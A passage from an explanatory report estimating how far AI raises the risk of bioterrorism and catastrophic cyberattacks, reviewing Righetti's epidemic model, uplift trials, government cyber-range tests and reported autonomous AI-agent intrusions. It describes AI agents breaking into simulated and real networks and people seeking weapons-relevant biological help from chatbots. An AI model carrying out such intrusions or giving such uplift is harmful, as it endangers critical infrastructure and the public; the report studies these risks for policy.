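In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI tries to estimate an annual risk using results like these. He was later one of the senior researchers on Active Site's trial. He considers only individuals and very small groups who make a virus and release it, and counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people.

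He divides potential attackers into three groups and multiplies the same factors for each:

attacks per year = people × share able × share not stopped × share attempting

He then adds the groups together and multiplies the total by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. He multiplies that by the number of deaths in an epidemic to get expected deaths per year.

The table shows his inputs. Where it gives two values, the second applies if AI becomes a capable laboratory coach and planner. He means that, in a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who make an influenza virus within three months, and that expert judges rate attack plans made with AI as satisfactory.

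| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share not stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0060, then 0.0121 | 0.0016, then 0.0343 | 0.0005, then 0.0104 |

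Without AI, 150,000 biologists × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. At a rate of 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.006 attacks a year. All three groups together would make 0.0081 attacks a year, or about one every 120 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%. With AI, there would be 0.057 attacks a year, and the annual chance of an epidemic would be about 1.1%.

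His own figures are 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it. They come from 100,000 simulations, each drawing every input at random from a range. The 90% ranges for the results run from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it.

The rate of attempts is the least certain input. Righetti bases it partly on about two cases in 30 years in which a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach. Public records may miss most attempts. Known incidents with the poison ricin in the United States average about 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If attempts are ten times as common as he assumes, both of his risk estimates are ten times too low. AI would still multiply the risk by seven, so that ratio is more reliable than either estimate.

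### Two problems with the printed figures

The summary of Righetti's report labels the third row of the table as the share of attackers who "would still be caught or stopped". This must be a mistake, because a more detailed table in the same report calls the same percentages a success rate, and only that reading fits the totals. Righetti reports that 981,000 people could carry out an attack with AI's help and that the annual chance of an epidemic is 1.05%. Treating the percentages as success rates gives about 1.1 million people and 1.1%, while treating them as failure rates gives 3.1 million people and 2.7%.

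The value for the two less expert groups also varies within the report, from 26% in the detailed tables to 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 33% would raise the annual chance with AI to about 1.4%, a small change compared with the width of the ranges.

The printed figures also don't multiply to the reported number of deaths. Righetti puts the deaths in an epidemic at 2.5 million, and 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750 a year, but he reports 2,000. With AI, the product is about 26,000, but he reports 14,000.

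The figures differ because the table mixes medians and means. The reported results are medians, the middle values of the simulations, whereas 2.5 million is a mean. The mean can be far above the median when a few values are very large. If an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median is 1 million and the mean is 3.7 million. Righetti's range for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million, which suggests a median of about 1 million. Using that median instead gives 1,500 deaths a year without AI and 10,500 with it, which is closer to his results. Some of his other central values also seem closer to means than medians, which is probably why multiplying them gives 124,000 people who could carry out an attack without AI, while his simulations give 89,000.

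This matters for anyone who uses the estimate to set a budget, because expected harm is a mean. If the simulated deaths follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), ranges as wide as Righetti's imply a mean about four times the median. The expected number of deaths would then be about 8,000 a year without AI and 57,000 with it, compared with medians of 2,000 and 14,000. The means are higher mostly because of a small chance of a very bad epidemic.

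### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

Righetti's condition refers only to science graduates, but he also changes several other inputs. He assumes that an AI model able to coach graduates would also help biologists and people with no scientific training, and that more people would try if they thought they were likely to succeed. Adding these changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

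| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Success also rises in the other two groups | 0.69% |
| Attempts per capable person also double outside the PhD group | 1.14% |

The 10-point rise alone roughly triples the risk. The rest of the increase depends on the additional assumptions, which seem reasonable, but no laboratory trial of graduates would confirm them.

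Righetti keeps the share of attackers who are not stopped the same, even though his scenario includes better planning. He reasons that the few novices who could make a virus without AI would be unusually able, and therefore unusually good at avoiding detection. Those who needed AI to do it would be more ordinary, which would roughly cancel the benefit of better plans.

### How far the trial is from the 10-point condition

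In Active Site's trial, the success rate on the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower for people with AI than for people without it. Because there were few successes, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. But in the combined analysis, people with AI were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to succeed at the core tasks, with an upper limit of 2.35 times. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, that would be a gain of about 2 points, or at most 9. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not meet the condition.

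The trial was also easier in some ways than the task in Righetti's condition, because the organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. It was harder in other ways, because participants had eight weeks instead of three months and used ordinary chatbots without specialised software. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

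If AI multiplied everyone's success rate in the model by the trial's figure of 1.4, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise by the same factor, from 0.16% to 0.23%. At the trial's upper limit of 2.6, it would rise to about 0.42%. An increase from 1% to 11% among science graduates is elevenfold, far more than anything the trial suggests for mid-2025.

The true figure is probably higher than 0.23% for the models of late 2026, because they give better advice, but it is unclear how much higher. Fixing the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found might double the success rate on one task, but an attacker would also have to complete the other tasks.

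Trials with novices also leave out biologists with PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of the model's risk without AI. If AI doubled their success rate and helped nobody else, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise to 0.28%, more than if it multiplied everyone's success rate by 1.4. So a trial could find no benefit for novices even while AI was raising the risk by helping experts.

### What the forecasters expected

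The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave median estimates of 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Unlike Righetti's figures, these include attacks by states and larger groups, but they count only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The institute says superforecasters and specialists gave similar results, although superforecasters in some earlier tournaments were much less worried about catastrophes than specialists were.

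Righetti used the same survey as one of his sources, so these forecasts are not independent support for his estimate. He also asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review his model. Their median estimates were a little lower than his, at 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. The superforecasters thought attempts would be more common than he did, and that fewer people outside the sciences could afford the equipment. These differences were small compared with the disagreements within each group. The reviewers read his draft before they answered, which may have pulled their estimates towards his.

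The experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a written test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. This is puzzling, because the second condition seems much more dangerous. Perhaps the experts thought that a model with expert knowledge would also help skilled attackers, or perhaps they did not compare the two questions closely.

Novices in Active Site's trial got little if any help from AI, even though the models they used included OpenAI's o3, which met the written-test condition. Taken literally, the forecast implies that the risk rose fivefold when o3 passed the test. The trial suggests that the test was a poor guide to how much AI would help novices, but it doesn't show how much o3 could help a trained virologist.

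Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory, expecting it to more than double their success. Dangerous capabilities may therefore arrive sooner than the survey assumed, but an AI with a given test score may add less risk.

### States, larger groups and design tools

Righetti leaves out state weapons programmes, saying that they need a separate analysis. States already have the equipment and scientists to make known viruses, so AI coaching in the laboratory would add little to what they can do. But their programmes could still add a lot to the total risk. If five states had secret programmes, each with a 0.1% annual chance of causing an epidemic through an attack or a leak, together they would add about 0.5% a year, more than three times Righetti's estimate for lone attackers without AI. The 0.1% is an assumption,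 and nobody outside those programmes could know whether it was too high or too low.

Groups with some money and organisation fall between lone attackers and states. One assessment that Righetti cites puts their chance of success at 40% to 50%, compared with at most 5% for novices. Such groups could also use weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks a moderately well-funded group could perhaps carry out such an attack, but a lone attacker could not.

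Biological design tools are AI models that specialise in biological data, such as the sequences of proteins or genes, and help scientists design new sequences. Until recently, people needed a lot of expertise to use them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI models may make these tools easier to use and harder to restrict. Many of these tools are openly available. If a tool is restricted, a general model might imitate it using published papers and open software, restore abilities that the tool's developers removed, or find an alternative.

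Righetti's main estimate does not include these tools, but another of his scenarios covers their most dangerous possible effect. In that scenario, AI also helps to design a virus that experts think is likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because he assumes each epidemic would be much deadlier. Unlike an AI coach, which mainly adds attackers, a design tool mainly makes each successful attack worse.

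There is less evidence about how close AI is to this. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that models could retrieve genetic sequences from databases but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI models made for biology make fewer of the kinds of errors that held back their participants.

### Evidence about intent

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence about who seeks this kind of help. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report includes five cases of biological research that could have helped to develop weapons, and the company banned accounts as a result. In one case, a user wanted help with a grant application for research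 that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the users were scientists and Anthropic could not tell whether their purposes were legitimate. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's work on such threats, said that nobody openly announces a plan to kill everyone.

These five cases can't be used to estimate how often people attempt attacks, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, may have missed others, and can't see what people do with open-weight models. The five users might also all be innocent. Even if one was planning an attack, that would be consistent with Righetti's model. When applied to everyone in his three groups, including the people who would fail, his rates imply two or three attempts a year worldwide. The cases may still be relevant to risk because they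 show that trained scientists are also using AI for sensitive work, and these scientists need less help than the novices in the trials.

The British security service MI5 also takes the threat seriously, but doesn't claim that an attack is imminent. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said in an October speech that AI could change the threat from biological weapons but that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. MI5 has set up a centre to assess threats from AI. The service can see evidence of intent that academic researchers can't, but the speech gave no figure that could be used in a risk model.

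### Whether AI has reached the danger thresholds

Developers have to decide how dangerous a model is before anyone knows whether people will misuse it. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise more protection. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds.

Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. The table compares these judgements with the conditions that forecasters and Righetti used.

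| Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | Yes, in April 2025 |
| AI does well on long written questions about biological threats | Probably, in 2025 |
| AI enables 10 percentage points more science graduates to make an influenza virus | Probably not by the models of mid-2025 |
| AI gives significant help with known kinds of weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached this |
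| AI gives significant help with new kinds of weapons | Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this |

A developer may treat a threshold as reached because it can no longer rule the danger out, which is a weaker claim than saying a trial has demonstrated the danger. Anthropic's language has moved in this direction. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company described its models from 2025 as well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but said "we cannot make that same assurance" about its current models. None of the five biological cases involved its most capable models.

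The judgement about Mythos 5.2 is harder to check, because a new kind of weapon is one that nobody has made, and no safe trial could test for it directly. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the company's tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

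## How much AI raises the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological attacks because they happen every day, which gives researchers many past cases, and because an AI model can safely attack a simulated network from start to finish. But the results seem to conflict. In a randomised trial that ended in January 2026, people with AI did little better at carrying out whole attacks than people without it. By December, AI models were breaking into well-protected simulated networks on their own, and attackers had used AI agents against real organisations.

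### A trial with human attackers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The 157 participants, half of whom could use AI, included novices and people with technical skills. They worked through three chains of challenges, each resembling a complete attack.

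AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The researchers could not rule out chance for most of the effects they measured. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence about how much AI helps.

The trial was too small to detect moderate benefits. Even if all 157 participants had been novices and about half had succeeded, a gap of less than about 16 points would not have been statistically significant. Not all of them were novices, so the 18-point gap among novices may be due to chance or to a large benefit.

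AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. In the expected-harm formula, this would mainly increase the number of people making attempts. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither speedup is statistically significant, but if the one for novices is right, a novice could attempt more than twice as many attacks in a year without getting any better at them.

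The models also refused some requests from half of the people who used them, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. A criminal running an open-weight model without safeguards would not lose time to refusals.

### Tests of AI models working alone

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year.

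Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. On every attempt, Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours. The institute could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before Mythos began to fail.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on one called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that version's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems that no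 earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

The newest range, "Zero Energy", is much harder because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not deliberately plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate of at least 74% on this network.

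Real targets may be harder, because no security team was watching Zero Energy. A team that noticed the intrusion could have cut off the affected computers. Thesis9 adds that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users would face. Still, AISI's warning that its earlier ranges were weakly defended applies less to this one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

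Developers have not agreed on what level of cyber ability would be dangerous. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 policy, under which a model reaches the "High" threshold if it automates whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or automates the discovery and use of relevant flaws. The Zero Energy result fits that description fairly well. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would enable, which a simulation alone cannot measure. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, though it continued to test for these abilities.

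### Attacks on real organisations

In May 2026, *Use of AI in vulnerability management*, from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, called the scale of autonomous AI attacks unclear. Reports of such attacks became more specific over the rest of the year. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned a large operation using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believes the attacker used AI to develop a way to exploit the flaw, and Google may have stopped the attack before it began. CyberInsider, citing Google's data, reports that in under six hours a criminal used AI agents to build and launch a large campaign to steal login details.

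Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes what the company's analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from end to end (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system looked for flaws and broke into targets with no person involved. Its operators left comments in Russian, and their targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. The failure of these sites would not endanger many lives, but Google thinks it highly likely that attackers will keep using such systems against organisations around the world.

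A week later, Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) announced Switzerland's first confirmed attacks by AI agents. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there were five attacks and that the attackers got in four times. They targeted three operators of critical infrastructure, which covers electricity, drinking water and telecoms, and got into two of them. There were no major outages. The agency had first said that every known attack succeeded, and nobody has explained why the count changed.

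Victims rarely notice or report attacks that fail, so four out of five is not a success rate. The cases are also a small part of the total, since the Swiss agency received 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about 33 a month. But the agency expects fast, successful attacks to become more common, and the number of attack agents it can find online has almost doubled since October.

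*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), the broadest public record, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some or all of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

In the other 197 attacks, AI only assisted a person, for example by imitating a voice. The ledger grades 146 of the 289 attacks as confirmed, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. It lists 25 as attacks that AI ran on its own. Google calls the November case the first of its kind, so the ledger seems to use a looser standard than Google does.

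The ledger counts published reports, so it includes only what people noticed and wrote up. Part of the increase may come from security companies looking harder for AI and journalists taking more interest in it. These explanations account for the rising total better than for the change in what AI does. The share of attacks in which AI did the work nearly tripled in a year, even though journalists have as much reason as before to report a faked voice.

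### Why the trial and the incidents can both be right

Participants in RAND's trial were not professional criminals, and they used models released before Mythos, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The incidents of late 2026 involve experienced attackers with newer models. The trial also measured how well a person works with AI. If the person limits performance, an AI system working alone can do better, just as AI alone often outscored the novices who were using it to answer biology questions.

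Scale also matters because criminals can try thousands of targets and exploit any they break into, whereas participants in a trial have to attack the target the researchers give them. An agent that could break into only one organisation in 1,000 would have about ten victims after trying 10,000, but most likely none after 157 attempts. The Swiss agency says the agents it investigated relied on weak passwords and known flaws, so they didn't need to get past good defences.

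The trial is therefore fair evidence that 2025 AI did not turn novices into capable hackers, but poor evidence about what skilled groups can do with 2026 AI. Repeating the trial with current models that don't refuse requests would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

### What a computer worm might cost

A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much damage AI could add by helping people create worms that destroy or lock data. They chose worms because the two most expensive cyberattacks so far were probably WannaCry and NotPetya, both worms from 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which puts WannaCry close to SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe and NotPetya far above it.

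The model has three parts: how many people could make such a worm, how many would be willing to release it, and how much damage it would do.

The hardest part of a catastrophic cyberattack to develop is what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that works without any mistake by the user. Their best evidence is a leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers released exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya, which suggests that the attackers had lacked only the exploits. However, Halstead and Righetti also say that states have carried out the recent major attacks, so the leak doesn't prove that a lone hacker could have done the rest.

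Evidence that people would be willing to attempt such an attack comes from 1998 to 2005, when individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. They stopped mainly because security improved, so Halstead and Righetti expect many people to try again if AI makes it easy. However, most of the early worms did not destroy data on the scale of NotPetya, and people who would release a nuisance worm may not be willing to disable hospitals.

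Halstead and Righetti think the world was lucky that the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 didn't do more damage. They think the worst versions of these attacks could have cost about $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which halted it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers meant to limit it to Ukraine, but it spread around the world anyway.

They then consider what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. If states have a 10% chance of releasing a destructive worm in a given year, and there are 1,000 moderately skilled hackers of whom one is capable, AI would raise the number of capable hackers to 250. If each capable hacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a worm that year, the chance of at least one worm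 is

1 − (0.9 × 0.999^250)

or about 30%, compared with about 10% before. At $10 billion per worm, expected damage from the first worm would rise from $1 billion a year to $3 billion.

In this example, AI multiplies the number of hackers capable of a catastrophic cyberattack by 250, but the risk only triples because states could already carry out such an attack. The result depends heavily on how willing the hackers are to attack.

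| Yearly chance that a capable hacker releases a worm | Chance of a worm with 1 capable hacker | Chance of a worm with 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 93% |

Halstead and Righetti's model implies that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the overall risk directly. In those estimates, AI roughly tripled the median chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 and raised total expected damage to tens of billions of dollars. The report puts the increase in total expected damage at two- to fivefold in one place and three- to fivefold in another.

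The two sets of dollar figures are compatible because one covers only the first worm of the year and the other covers all of them. If total damage tripled to $30 billion a year, AI would be responsible for $20 billion of it, which over five years would reach the $100 billion threshold in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. But governments and companies would respond to losses on that scale by improving their defences, so the later years would probably cost less than the first.

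Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they had read a draft of the report, which may have pulled their answers towards the authors' view. They disagreed most about how willing states would be and how capable mid-level attackers are. They assumed by default that the model was open-weight and had no safeguards. The median respondents thought that safeguards and early access for defenders would each lower the risk.

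Nobody has shown that AI has reached the level in the scenario. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos. Halstead and Righetti consider those dates conservative. They say the scenario's condition had not been met when they wrote, because the public could not use Mythos without strong safeguards, but that an open-weight model of the same ability might meet it.

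### Other models and the cost of ordinary cybercrime

SaferAI, the research organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method, has used it to build nine risk models of different cyberattacks. Each one converts an AI model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark into changes in the terms of the expected-harm formula. Together they cover more kinds of attack than Halstead and Righetti's model of a worm, and can show which kinds AI helps most. But they depend on benchmarks that can still distinguish between strong AI models. Once an AI model completes nearly every task, as Mythos did on AISI's longest ones, its score can hardly rise even if the danger does.

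Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, propose Bayesian networks instead. These are diagrams of uncertain quantities in which each one's probability depends on the ones that lead to it. A network can include skill as a separate quantity, which avoids the error of multiplying average pass rates when some attackers are much more skilled than others. Its probabilities can also be updated with partial evidence. In the earlier example with equal numbers of skilled and unskilled attackers, if an attacker passes the first step, the chance that they are skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and their chance of passing the second step rises from 50% to 82%. However, someone has to estimate every link in the diagram, usually with little data.

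Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion a year for the cost of cybercrime. This is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It is based on a survey of businesses in Britain, a survey of individuals in the United States, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. It includes the cost of defence but not stolen trade secrets or damaged reputations.

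The FBI's figure is far lower. In 2024 it received 859,532 complaints about internet crime, with losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. The larger estimate is 30 times as high, but the FBI mainly hears from Americans. If the United States suffers a quarter of the world's losses, roughly its share of the world economy, the larger estimate implies US losses of $125 billion, seven or eight times the FBI's figure. Unreported crimes and the cost of defence could account for the remaining gap. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound.

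The baseline matters when estimating AI's effect as a percentage. A 10% increase in losses would be $50 billion a year on the larger estimate and $1.7 billion on the FBI's. The baseline matters much less for catastrophes. Even NotPetya's $10 billion would be only 2% of a normal year's losses on the larger estimate.

Most of the estimates are older than the models they would need to describe.

| Evidence | When researchers collected it | Before Mythos? |
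|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues' trial | September 2025 to January 2026 | Yes |
| Survey by Halstead and Righetti | July 2025 to January 2026 | Yes |
| SaferAI's nine models | 2025 | Yes |
| Baseline of $500 billion a year | Early 2026, from older data | Yes |
| AISI's Zero Energy tests | Late 2026 | No |
| Swiss and Google reports of attacks by AI agents | 2026 | No |

The newer evidence shows what AI can do and that attackers are using it, but it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. The older estimates do, but for a world in which AI was much less capable. Halstead and Righetti's estimate of a threefold rise is the most useful of these because it depends on a condition rather than a date, so it applies whenever an open-weight model meets that condition.

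### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

When a software company fixes a flaw, attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. The risk then depends on whether organisations install the fix before attackers can use the flaw. Otto reports that the makers of PHP, software that runs many websites, fixed two serious flaws on 21 October 2026, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

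If half of all organisations install a fix within 30 days, and half of the remainder in the next 30, an attacker who needs two days to prepare will find 95% of them still exposed, compared with 50% for an attacker who needs a month. For half to have the fix within two days, organisations would have to install it 15 times as fast. The Swiss agency now wants critical fixes in place within 24 hours, which many small organisations will find very hard.

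Fast patching doesn't help against zero-days, since no fix exists yet. Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of 8 per month in 2025. One month is a small sample, and a single group can use several zero-days at once. The count also doesn't show how many of them attackers found with AI.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances. But attackers need only one flaw, so defenders have to fix nearly all of them. If a program has 100 serious flaws and attackers have a 1% chance of finding each one, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If AI then helps defenders fix 95 of the flaws but gives attackers a 20% chance of finding each of the other five, the attackers' overall chance rises slightly, to 67%. If defenders fix 99, it falls to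 20%. On these assumptions, AI leaves defenders better off only once they have fixed almost all the flaws.

Defenders can also catch intruders who are already inside. If a security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, one who needs 20 hours goes unnoticed 12% of the time, while an AI agent that needs only five hours goes unnoticed 59% of the time. But Google says that the automated tools it found gave up stealth for speed. If that raises the hourly chance of detection to 30%, the five-hour agent goes unnoticed only 17% of the time. An organisation that monitors its network closely may therefore lose little to faster attackers, while one that doesn't monitor its network loses a great deal.

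Defenders have a head start when the best models are closed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If this gap stays the same, open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its results can't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the recent jumps. It also found that the open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it tested.

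For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders when the target is slow to install fixes or doesn't monitor its network. The balance is much less clear for large, well-run organisations. Halstead and Righetti also consider the overall effect uncertain. An attack on either group could cause a catastrophe, because hospitals and water companies are often slow to install fixes, and almost everyone depends on software from a few large companies.

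### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

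The US government had already warned of the discoveries in two notices on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA called them "a significant threat", whereas three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if hardly anyone can exploit the weaknesses today but they would do great damage once more people could.

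If the mathematics behind an encryption system has a weakness, everyone who relies on it has to switch to a different system, whereas a company can usually fix a software flaw with an update. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to complete their own switch several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Most organisations have fewer specialists and will probably take longer. Switching also can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

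The discovery also shows defenders gaining from AI. Two companies that wanted to prevent harm found the weaknesses first and told the government, and a replacement already exists. How much this helps depends on how soon somebody else finds the same thing, and the companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months would leave little time, but AISI measured it with tests of hacking skills and counted from a model's release, so it may not apply to mathematical discoveries by unreleased models. Outsiders can't quantify the risk without knowing which systems are affected.

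### From costly attacks to mass deaths

The estimates above are in dollars. None gives a probability that a cyberattack will kill thousands of people, and there is no precedent from which to calculate one. WannaCry and NotPetya disrupted organisations around the world but caused nowhere near that many deaths.

A cyberattack could kill many people only if it stopped something they need to stay alive and if backups and manual controls failed too. A region of 50 million people normally has about 1,200 deaths a day. If a long power failure raised deaths by 10%, about 120 more people would die each day, which would pass SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths on the first day. At that rate, the failure would have to last more than two years to cause 100,000 deaths, the number the Forecasting Research Institute uses for epidemics. To cause 100,000 deaths in a month, it would have to raise daily deaths to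 nearly four times their normal level, which would probably require water, heating, hospitals and food supplies to fail together.

An attack on a facility that handles hazardous substances could kill people faster. The Swiss agency has worked on a pilot project for such facilities because digital controls are making them more vulnerable. It also reported in November that attackers were still getting into poorly protected cooling systems in Switzerland and elsewhere in Europe, though it did not attribute those attacks to AI. An attack on one hazardous facility would usually harm only people nearby, so mass deaths would require an unusually bad accident or attacks on many facilities at once.

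AI could make simultaneous attacks easier. Skilled people are scarce, and a team attacking one power company can't give its full attention to another. A group with a capable model can run many copies of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success against Zero Energy cost $50, and at that price 10,000 attempts would cost $500,000. But real industrial systems differ from one another and often have mechanical protections that software can't override, so breaking into an operator's office network is only a first step. In the Swiss cases, attackers got into two operators of critical infrastructure but caused no major outage.

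Few attackers would want to cause a catastrophe. Criminals usually want their victims to survive and pay, and a state that shut down another country's power grid would risk a war. But an attack can spread far beyond what its makers intended, as NotPetya did, so a cyberweapon meant for a single country might cause mass deaths. A worm that got out of control would be most dangerous if it reached hospitals, power companies and water suppliers at the same time and they could not restore their systems before their reserves ran out.

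## Whether restricting access lowers the risk, and what it costs

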